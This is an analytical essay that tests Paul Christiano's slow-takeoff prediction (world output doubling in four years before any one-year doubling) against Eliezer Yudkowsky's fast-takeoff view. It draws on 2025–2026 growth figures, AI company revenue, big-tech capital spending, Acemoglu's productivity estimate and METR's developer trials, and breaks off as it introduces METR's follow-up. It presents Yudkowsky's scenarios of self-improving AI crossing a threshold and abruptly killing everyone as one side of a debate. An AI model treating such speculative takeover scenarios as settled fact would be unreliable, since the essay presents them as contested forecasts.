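# AI's Measured Economic Impact as a Test of Christiano's Slow-Takeoff Prediction

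## Christiano's prediction and Yudkowsky's reply

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People who expect a takeoff disagree about what the economy will look like as it approaches. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, predicted in 2018 that AI would visibly transform the world economy before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects the economy to stay near its usual path until the end.

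Christiano's view is called slow takeoff, or continuous takeoff. On the rival view, fast takeoff, AI has comparatively little economic effect until very powerful AI arrives abruptly. The word "slow" is confusing here. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) points out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reserves the term for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. Christiano means a few years of growth faster than anyone has ever seen. Even *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticizes him, describes his takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view.

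Christiano's prediction concerns world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide in a year. This is also called gross world product, and is the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Economists studying the effect of a technology usually also track labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. TFP grows when output rises by more than additional labour and capital can explain. AI could raise both measures for years without world output growing nearly as fast as Christiano predicts.

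### The doubling criterion

In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

Output growing at a constant annual rate g doubles in n years when (1 + g)ⁿ = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, a four-year doubling about 19%, a two-year doubling about 41% and a one-year doubling 100%. The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October 2026 that it would grow 3.1% that year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In the same outlook, the IMF forecast 3.4% growth for 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global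 economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output rises 13% in four years and takes about 23 years to double. Christiano's criterion requires growth at roughly six times that rate for four years.

The growth need not be even. For example, output would double over four years with annual growth of 10%, 15%, 20% and 32%. AI Impacts read the criterion as requiring the four years to end before the one-year doubling starts, which is the sensible reading. Otherwise, three years of 5% growth followed by one year of 100% growth would count as a slow takeoff, since output would have more than doubled over the four years.

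Christiano's essay describes growth that accelerates hyperbolically. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: eight years, then four, then two, then one. On that path, the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. This is fast, but governments and companies would have several years in which they could hardly miss what was happening.

To see whether growth has always sped up this gradually, AI Impacts searched estimates of gross world product reaching far back into prehistory for any doubling in n years that had no earlier doubling in 4n years or less. They found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though the records are sparse. Christiano had thought that no plausible precedent would break his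 threshold, and he accepted the correction while doubting the ancient numbers. Every doubling since 3000 BC, including those of the Industrial Revolution, passes his test. The earlier exception is a little awkward for him because it seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, an upheaval of the kind people compare to AGI.

### Why weaker AI should come first

Christiano argues in the essay that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would itself transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so the transformation would start with the weaker systems. For example, he imagines AI that brings growth of 50% a year before there is AI that brings 100%, and he guesses that years separate the two, rather than months or decades. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce much of the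 essay in the transcript of a later dispute.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends mainly on the second, which Christiano supports with a claim about incentives. He argues that people who build AI want it to be useful, so they will make any improvement in usefulness as soon as they can, and usefulness will rise fairly steadily. By the same reasoning, if someone can raise a given sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AGI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits. He answers several objections in the same way. For example, he says that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. He thinks this pattern has an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons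 as the biggest exception.

The objection Christiano takes most seriously comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and their brains are similar in many ways. Yet only humans build nuclear plants. If the "slightly worse" AI compares to AGI as a chimpanzee does to a human, it won't be worth much, and AI will have little effect on the economy before AGI arrives. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander tried to convert the seven million years to an AI timescale. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since the 1950s, seven million years correspond to about one year. The comparison is forced, as Alexander acknowledged.

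Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for fitness in a chimpanzee's life, not for usefulness. Technology, science and the accumulation of culture contributed little to that fitness, and selection could not favor a trait because it would help distant descendants. Selection also acted mostly on individuals, while the great advantages of human intelligence go to groups. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at science could therefore go unmade for a long time. A trait can improve suddenly if nobody has been optimizing it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales soar on the day it remembers. Christiano argues that AI developers, by contrast, will be optimizing for usefulness the whole time.

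Yudkowsky thinks this misses what the example shows. He argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to something like a chimpanzee, and the resulting brain, which evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, could also handle metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concludes that there must be small design changes that open up many domains at once, regardless of what evolution selected for, and that AI developers may come upon one before their narrower systems have had time to reshape the economy.

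*Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises a different objection, that even if evolution overlooked something simple, people can do the same. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the design of a modern system to an automatic training process, which they understand poorly and may be unable to direct towards the abilities they want. The essay gives only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. It nonetheless reports only a small shift in belief towards very fast takeoff. A footnote offers what may be Christiano's best defence on economics, which is that an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be economically useful because people fill those gaps, whereas an animal must be competent all round to survive.

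### Precursors, regulators and the trend line

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in a chat channel, and Christiano joined him there that evening. Yudkowsky granted that every powerful AI will have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He said that no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions a year earlier, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. His clearest example is a nuclear pile. When each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, the chain reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows without limit, so a tiny change in design produces an enormous change in output. He expects self-improving AI to cross a similar threshold.

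Most of these examples concern a single invention or firm, while Christiano's claim is about a whole industry that already attracts heavy investment. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point, saying that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their most important technology. Christiano answered the threshold argument by saying that somebody would have crossed the threshold sooner and more slowly. If the final system can go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and that one would have gone first. This is a strong reply if capability rises smoothly and many developers are working on the same problems. Yudkowsky doubts both conditions. He thinks the decisive system may well be an odd prototype outside the main area of investment, as the first atomic pile was outside the main area of military research.

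Yudkowsky's other main objection is that regulators and slow-moving institutions would keep AI's gains out of GDP until an AI appeared that could act without permission. A vaccine takes a day to design and years to get approved, so on this view an AI that designs one in an hour changes almost nothing. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration, and self-driving cars might not be approved until after the world had ended. Christiano listed what he thought AI could improve regardless (factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines) and said that some places might refuse to build, but that the whole world was unlikely to.

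Yudkowsky's forecast follows from these two objections. He wrote that world output tends to keep to its usual path, and that only something like an AGI that builds its own molecular machinery could knock it off permanently. He complained that Christiano's essay wrongly described people like him as expecting growth to leap from 3% a year to 3,000%. He instead expects growth of about 5% a year, followed by everyone dying within seconds. If whatever the machines do afterwards counts as the first one-year doubling, he readily predicted that no four-year doubling would come before it.

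### The 10% marker and the missing bet

A test that resolves at the end of the world is of limited use, so Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an earlier one. They traded guesses about AI revenue and spending, and late in the conversation Christiano proposed 10% growth in world output in a single year, before any catastrophe, as a marker. He called this very likely, though perhaps too late to be helpful. Ten percent is close to the annual growth rate of an eight-year doubling, so it would be an early stage of the path his criterion describes.

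Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to get, again because of politics. He wanted to exclude growth that only made up for a pandemic. But he said that if growth reached 10% and the cause was clearly AI spreading everywhere, he would feel fairly good about agreeing that "Paul's Prophecy", as he called it, was beginning to come true. He did not say this would refute him, since his model was compatible with AI getting "its fingers into enough separate weakly-generalizing pies" to produce that much growth while AGI was still some way off.

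Christiano and Yudkowsky did not agree on a bet about growth in that conversation. Christiano acknowledged that the terms were lopsided, telling Yudkowsky "you don't get to win until doom". Growth of 10% would count in Christiano's favor in the year it happened, but ordinary growth could never conclusively favor Yudkowsky while the world still existed. Yudkowsky asked what would support his view before the end, and Christiano could suggest only vague things, such as a sudden jump in a field where people were already trying hard. They agreed to work something out later.

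Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be slow. He has put the probability of fast takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it, at about 30%, and that of the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky describes at 10% to 20%.

### What small effects can show

Christiano's criterion requires a four-year doubling of world output to finish before the first one-year doubling begins, but it sets no dates. World growth of 3% in 2026 is what he should expect if AGI is thirty years away, but his prediction will probably fail if AGI is three years away. If the four-year doubling starts in January 2027, it ends in December 2030, and the first one-year doubling cannot begin until 2031. Counting 2026 as the first of the four years would move these dates up by a year, but after growth of 3.1% in 2026, output would have to rise by about 25% in each of the next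 three years. Christiano accepted this kind of reasoning in 2021. Asked what he would say if all hell broke loose in 2025, he answered that his prediction would have been wrong, as long as the phrase meant machines enclosing the sun and not just that things felt crazy.

Ordinary growth is little evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because both men expect it for as long as AGI is far off. Christiano has complained about this more than once, and in 2023 he argued that rising AI revenue was already evidence for his side. Others would use a different measure; *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* opposes using GDP. But if world output is the measure, a rough calculation shows how much the test depends on dates.

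Christiano put the probability of fast takeoff at 30%. Let p be the probability that explosive growth is now so close that a slow takeoff would already have lifted world output above its trend. Under fast takeoff, growth stays on trend however close explosive growth is. Under slow takeoff, it is still on trend with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, observing growth on trend changes the probability of fast takeoff to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − p)). If p is 10%, this is 32%, barely above the original 30%. If p is 50%, it is 46%. Today's small effects count strongly against Christiano's prediction only for somebody who is nearly sure that explosive growth is close. If p is 90%, the probability of fast takeoff rises to 81%.

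## AI revenue and investment

World output may stay near its trend until late in a takeoff, but AI revenue and investment should move sooner. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed both at length in their 2021 conversation. Christiano guessed that about $100 billion a year was then going into hardware research and development (R&D), and about $10 billion into AI R&D. He said he was "betting on something more like trillions" before the end of the takeoff. He expected most of that money to come from people hoping for future profits, but he thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions too. He pictured Google and its peers growing to 10% to 20% of the US economy, and estimated that Google alone was then 1%.

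Yudkowsky replied that all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, mainly because he expected bureaucracy to keep AI from earning trillions of dollars. AI revenue on that scale is therefore one of the few things he and Christiano disagreed about that anyone could observe before the world ended.

### Revenue so far

AI revenue is well short of the trillions but growing very fast. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

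Companies also report annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together, these come to about $131 billion. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, the combined figure was $100 billion in July. Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI, so the industry's total is higher, but one trillion dollars would be nearly eight times the combined revenue of these two companies.

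Christiano did not say that this would happen by 2026. If the $131 billion tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in less than two years and $10 trillion in about four. He also said in 2021 that AI could get "pretty seamlessly" to a few hundred billion dollars a year just by absorbing money that technology companies were already spending on R&D. Revenue is now approaching that level.

Christiano's one forecast for a particular product was far too low. He thought Codex, a code-writing model OpenAI had just released, was still not useful. He suggested that its value might climb quickly to under $10 million a year and then double every year. Five doublings from $10 million make $320 million. Businesses spent about a hundred times as much on AI coding in 2026, $34 billion, according to Rojas (2026) in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. That figure covers the whole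 market, but Rojas also reports that a single company's assistant has most of it, so that product alone exceeds the forecast by a factor of more than fifty. Going from $10 million to $34 billion in five years takes roughly fivefold growth every year, so even if the estimate is several times too high, spending has grown much faster than Christiano suggested.

This favors Yudkowsky, but only weakly, because his forecast allowed for very different outcomes. He had offered to bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's Codex curve. He also said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. Still, Christiano had said that big jumps in value would surprise him, and Rojas describes a market that barely existed two years ago. In Christiano's favor, he predicted that crappy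 coding assistants would give way to slightly less crappy ones, and that they would speed up coding very significantly before the end. He expected their usefulness, not just the profit from them, to rise smoothly.

### Investment

Investment has come much closer to the trillions. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures from company results and earnings calls collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the combined total is likely to reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

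Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and the rest went to its other businesses. But Christiano's trillions included new computing clusters as well as research, so it makes sense to count data centers. The companies have also committed to spending much more. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur half of that by the end of 2030. These two sums shouldn't be added together, because Anthropic is a Google customer and both may include some of the same machines.

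Christiano was also right about why people would spend the money. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that it was negative in the third quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. Companies accept a drop like this because they expect the spending to bring future profits, not because of present ones.

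Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if R&D spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because one project could then far surpass everything before it. Spending has grown more slowly than that. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has roughly tripled in two years. Yudkowsky wondered why Christiano needed trillions, when hundreds of billions spread over many competitors would already make it hard for anyone to pull ahead. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead would be hard but said it could still happen.

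### Christiano's 2023 argument

By 2023 Christiano thought AI revenue was already evidence for slow takeoff. He pointed out that on both the slow and fast views, AI has a large effect on total output only fairly close to explosive growth, meaning output doubling every year. To get evidence sooner, he asked how much money AI would make before then. On the slow view, general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. On the fast view they would earn less, but nobody had told him how much less, so he spread that view's forecast evenly on a log scale from $10 million a year (ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion.

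Under the fast view, probability is spread evenly on a log scale, so each of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion gets one sixth. Revenue of $1 billion is two steps up, so it had a 2/3 chance of getting that far. Under the slow view this was practically certain, so reaching $1 billion favors slow takeoff by a factor of 1 ÷ 2/3, or 3/2. The factor rises to 3 at $100 billion, which is four steps up, and to 6 at $1 trillion.

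Christiano once gave fast takeoff a 30% probability, or odds of 3 to 7. Dividing those odds by 3 gives 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%. The $131 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI now earn gives a factor of about 3.2. At $1 trillion in revenue, the probability would fall below 7%, so on this argument most of the reduction has already happened.

Christiano put AI revenue in 2023 at about $1 billion and thought it was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, or sooner. His forecast was again too low. By the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were taking in nearly $5 billion a quarter.

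Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, objected that Christiano was attributing claims to him that he hadn't made. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff, but he doesn't think language models are an early form of AGI, so his view of takeoff doesn't imply anything about how much they will earn. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium. He said it would be silly to treat that law as giving equal probability to every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, and then count the measured half-life against it.

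Byrnes added that AI's early revenue was always to be expected. Translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using bad machine translation in the 1990s, so no sensible person could have thought that AI revenue would stay below $1 billion. Slow takeoff makes the obvious prediction that AI will earn more than $1 billion and the controversial prediction that it will earn more than $100 trillion. Confirming the first provides almost no evidence for the second.

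Christiano answered that Byrnes could hold any view about AGI, but that a view about takeoff speed is also a view about everything that comes before AGI. If ordinary AI transforms the world first, that is a slow takeoff. Christiano reasoned that Byrnes must therefore believe ordinary AI will stop short of that, and asked where. Byrnes suggested that it might level off at about the importance of the internet or the automobile. Christiano asked why it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. He granted that Byrnes could reasonably put all the improbability between those two figures, in which case the whole update would come in that range. He also accepted that the range might extend to $100 trillion, which would lower today's factor from 3.2 to about 2.4.

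Byrnes's argument is stronger for the revenue seen so far, and Christiano's is stronger for future revenue. In 2021 Yudkowsky listed developments that might occur within ten years without AGI, including a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI girlfriends, so he clearly did not expect AI revenue to stop at $10 million. Suppose instead that the fast view's forecast runs from $100 billion to $10 trillion. The present $131 billion would then favor slow takeoff by a factor of only 1.06, lowering a 30% probability of fast takeoff to 29%. Revenue of $1 trillion would favor slow takeoff by a factor of 2, lowering the 30% to 18%.

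Christiano himself pointed out one exception, which is that if AGI is coming very soon, ordinary AI may not have time to earn trillions, however useful it is.

### Growth that is too fast

Faster revenue growth has so far seemed to support Christiano's prediction. But AI can also grow too fast to meet his criterion, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

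Christiano has discussed a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is AI output plus the output of everything else. If everything else stays at 100 and AI output A multiplies by g every year, the first one-year doubling starts when 100 + gA = 2(100 + A), which gives A = 100/(g − 2). If AI output triples every year, that happens when A reaches 100. Four years earlier, A was 100/81, or about 1.2. Total output rose from about 101 to 200 over those four years, just short of doubling, so this case narrowly fails Christiano's criterion.

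| Yearly growth of AI output | Total output four years before the first one-year doubling | Total output when it starts | Growth in each of the four years | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 105 | 300 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | Yes |
| Threefold | 101 | 200 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | Just missed |
| Fourfold | 100 | 150 | 1%, 2%, 9%, 33% | No |

The threshold is just under threefold growth. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year instead of not growing, the threshold rises to about 3.2-fold, and threefold growth passes the test.

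None of these paths looks much like Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth followed by sudden death. Even with fourfold growth, output rises by 33% in the year before the one-year doubling. When that doubling starts, AI output is half as large as the rest of the economy, which would be tens of trillions of dollars in today's world economy. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's revenue test but a fast one by his doubling criterion. The doubling criterion is a bit unhelpful here because the relevant growth rates are so close to its boundary.

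Christiano thought the output of general AI systems was already more than tripling each year, and he raised his probability of fast takeoff, as defined by the doubling criterion, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. His probability of a very abrupt jump had fallen below 10%.

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew more than fivefold, from nearly $5 billion to $27 billion. If AI output kept growing at that rate until it dominated the economy, Christiano's criterion would fail by a wide margin. But growth seems to be slowing. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in the two months to the end of November. The rise from $100 billion in July to $131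 billion in the autumn would compound to roughly two- to threefold in a year, which would be slow enough to meet the criterion if AI output kept growing at that rate.

He also had a reason to expect a slower takeoff than the model implies. People and AI are not perfect substitutes today. They produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, so output starts rising while AI is still fairly weak. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of this effect, the difference in how long a task each can handle, would by itself make takeoff unambiguously slow. Others expect the effect to be negligible once AI can do whole jobs. The model can't settle this because it leaves out the effect.

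### Revenue, output and value

The figures above are for revenue, but the model concerns AI output, which can be worth more or less than what customers pay for it.

Competition can keep revenue well below the value of AI to its users. Yudkowsky raised this in 2021 because he worried that a bet on Codex's income would be unfair to him. If several companies sell similar coding tools, he said, they may earn much less than the tools are worth, and this may not change much as the tools improve. Something like this is already happening. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have grown by just over 50% instead of 47%. When prices fall, the amount of work that AI does grows faster than revenue, so AI output may be further above the threefold line than revenue is.

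Revenue can also overstate what AI adds to economic output. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers' use of tokens, the small units of text and other data that a model processes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers pay for these tokens even if they discard the resulting code. Some of the money would otherwise have gone to other software or to human workers, so total output does not rise by the full amount. And if a company buys access to a model and resells it inside a coding tool, both companies report revenue from the same work. Adding the $34 billion of coding spending to Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales would therefore count some revenue twice.

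Christiano also worried that AI revenue depends on unimportant facts about who owns what. If Google uses its own model to improve its advertising, no customer pays for the model and no AI revenue appears, though it would if Google bought the same service from OpenAI. He suggested that the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure, especially if technology companies put most of what their AI produces back into building more AI. But cost can overstate AI's value, since a company can spend heavily on computing that turns out to be worth very little.

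## Acemoglu's productivity estimate and METR's developer experiments

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, but not how much more they produce with it. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, used a model to estimate how much AI will raise productivity across the economy. METR, a research organization that began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, timed software developers working with and without AI. Acemoglu's estimate and METR's first results were far below what AI enthusiasts expected, though METR's later results are more favorable to AI.

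### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which making one activity cheaper raises productivity across the economy in proportion to that activity's share of GDP. For example, if restaurants made up 5% of GDP and cut their costs by 10%, TFP would rise by 0.5%. The gain from AI is therefore the GDP share of the tasks it affects times the average cost saving on those tasks.

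Acemoglu took these inputs from other people's research. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, but companies won't find it worthwhile to use AI for all of them. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that only 23% of the work computer vision could do would be profitable to automate, and Acemoglu applied the same percentage to AI in general, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. In experiments with workers, AI saved a little under 30% of labour costs. Labour makes up roughly half of total costs, so he put the saving in total costs at 14.4%. The resulting productivity gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year.

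He then argued that even this could be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, but some of AI's future effects will come in harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. Allowing for these tasks lowered his estimate to 0.53%. The reduction is about what you would get if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them. GDP should rise by more than TFP because companies will also invest in more capital. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu estimates GDP will rise by 1% to 1.5%.

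### Changing the inputs

One objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that its inputs are too low. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and reached a very different conclusion because they chose different inputs, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that generative AI could automate 40% of current labour income, almost twice Acemoglu's share. The table shows the formula's results for Acemoglu's inputs and for some higher ones.

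| Share of tasks AI could affect | Share of those that are profitable | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The third row assumes that companies profitably use AI for 80% of the tasks it could affect and save 40% on each. The resulting gain is almost ten times as large as Acemoglu's, but still only about 0.6% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objected to the April 2024 draft on similar grounds. The draft's estimate was 0.71% over ten years, and the post described 0.71 percentage points a year as plausible. That would compound to about 7% over a decade, close to the gain in the third row.

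The last row is a little misleading because Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes. If AI saved 40% on every task in the economy, the same resources would produce 1/0.6 times as much, a gain of 67% rather than 40%. Spread over ten years, this is growth of about 5% a year. Christiano's four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, so even this economy would fall far short unless the savings arrived much faster.

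There are good reasons to expect both the cost savings and the share of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate to rise. His cost savings come from experiments with early language models, and he applied them to a whole decade. A list of tasks exposed to AI written in 2018 would probably have left out graphic design and creative writing. Still, no plausible change to the cost savings alone would turn his 0.66% into a takeoff, so the share of tasks would have to grow enormously as well.

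### What the estimate leaves out

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity in four ways: by automating tasks that people do, helping people do their remaining tasks, making already automated work cheaper, and creating new tasks. His headline estimate covers the first two. He leaves out cheaper automation because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks than robots and earlier software do. That reasoning is questionable, since the technology behind language models also helps to train robots, steer cars and detect credit card fraud.

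Acemoglu also leaves out useful new tasks, although he says they could add more to productivity than cost savings do. He does discuss harmful new tasks, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, which may add to GDP while making people worse off. Estimating the good tasks as well as the bad ones would have been more balanced.

Acemoglu did not expect AI to bring large scientific advances within ten years, so his estimate includes no gain from faster research. This is the omission that matters most for takeoff, because the usual argument for explosive growth is that AI will speed up research, including research on AI, and that better technology will then speed up research again. His formula has no such feedback and only adds up one-time cost savings on some of the tasks in a fixed list.

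### What Acemoglu has said since

In June 2026 Acemoglu still estimated a productivity gain of about 0.55%, the figure from the original draft, and said that companies would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that for huge gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". Acemoglu doubted that AGI was near because, in his view, current models can't read a room or make unexpected connections between fields.

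By July, Acemoglu was willing to revise his estimate "up a little bit, but not radically", as he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026). He said that models had advanced faster than he expected, but that the applications companies need to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He allowed that AI agents might help build those applications, and said it would be a game-changer if small and medium-sized businesses could get many of them off the shelf within two or three years.

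Acemoglu's host, the economist Tyler Cowen, suggested that AI should add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as the computer boom did between 1995 and 1998. Acemoglu replied that companies had been making the necessary investments for about twenty years before that boom, and that growth over the whole period was not especially rapid. He expects AI to bring one or two very good years between 2024 and 2034, so a brief jump in productivity would not show that his forecast for the decade was wrong.

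### Why this can't settle the takeoff dispute

Acemoglu estimates the productivity gain from AI that cuts costs by 14.4% in less than 5% of the economy. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept that such AI would barely affect world output, because they disagree about far more capable systems.

Acemoglu's remark that huge gains need something close to AGI is more relevant than his 0.66% productivity estimate, but both sides of the takeoff debate can accept that too. They disagree about whether AI that is close to AGI will have time to transform the economy before AGI arrives, and Acemoglu doesn't say how long that will be.

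In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding. Yet they expect advanced economies to grow by perhaps 4% to 5% a year over the next ten to fifteen years, and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely. Their forecast challenges Christiano more directly than Acemoglu's estimate does. If AGI arrives within fifteen years and the rest of the world grows at a similar rate, the transformation Christiano predicted will not have come first. But Moll and Imas don't predict a one-year doubling either, so by the doubling criterion, neither a slow nor a fast takeoff would have happened by then.

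### METR's 2025 trial

Software is a good place to look for effects that Acemoglu's estimate might miss, because AI companies have focused on it and programmers adopted AI tools early. Trials with programmers also bear on Christiano's 2021 prediction that coding assistants would improve gradually and eventually speed up coding greatly.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI tools with 16 experienced developers. The developers worked on large, well-known open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had contributed to them for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow any AI tools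 or prohibit generative AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

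The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They had forecast that it would reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took about 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

Earlier experiments had found large speedups, but often on artificial tasks. In one, developers using AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, which is unusually easy for a language model because its training data probably contains many similar programs. Other researchers counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can increase these numbers by making code longer or splitting the same work into more pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

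The trial's main weakness is that it tested AI in a difficult setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards for new code, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The researchers examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that AI could still be useful elsewhere and that later models might speed up the same developers. One participant wrote that he used to look at social media while the AI was working and long after it had finished, though he was more careful during the trial.

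The result is some evidence against Christiano's prediction, but weaker than it first appears. Four years after he made the prediction, the best available tools still slowed down some expert programmers. But tools that improve gradually should become useful for easy work first and for experts' work later, so a trial of experts could find a slowdown even while the tools were improving steadily. A single trial can't show whether that was happening, so the natural next step was to repeat it.

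### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects took part, supplying more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the method.

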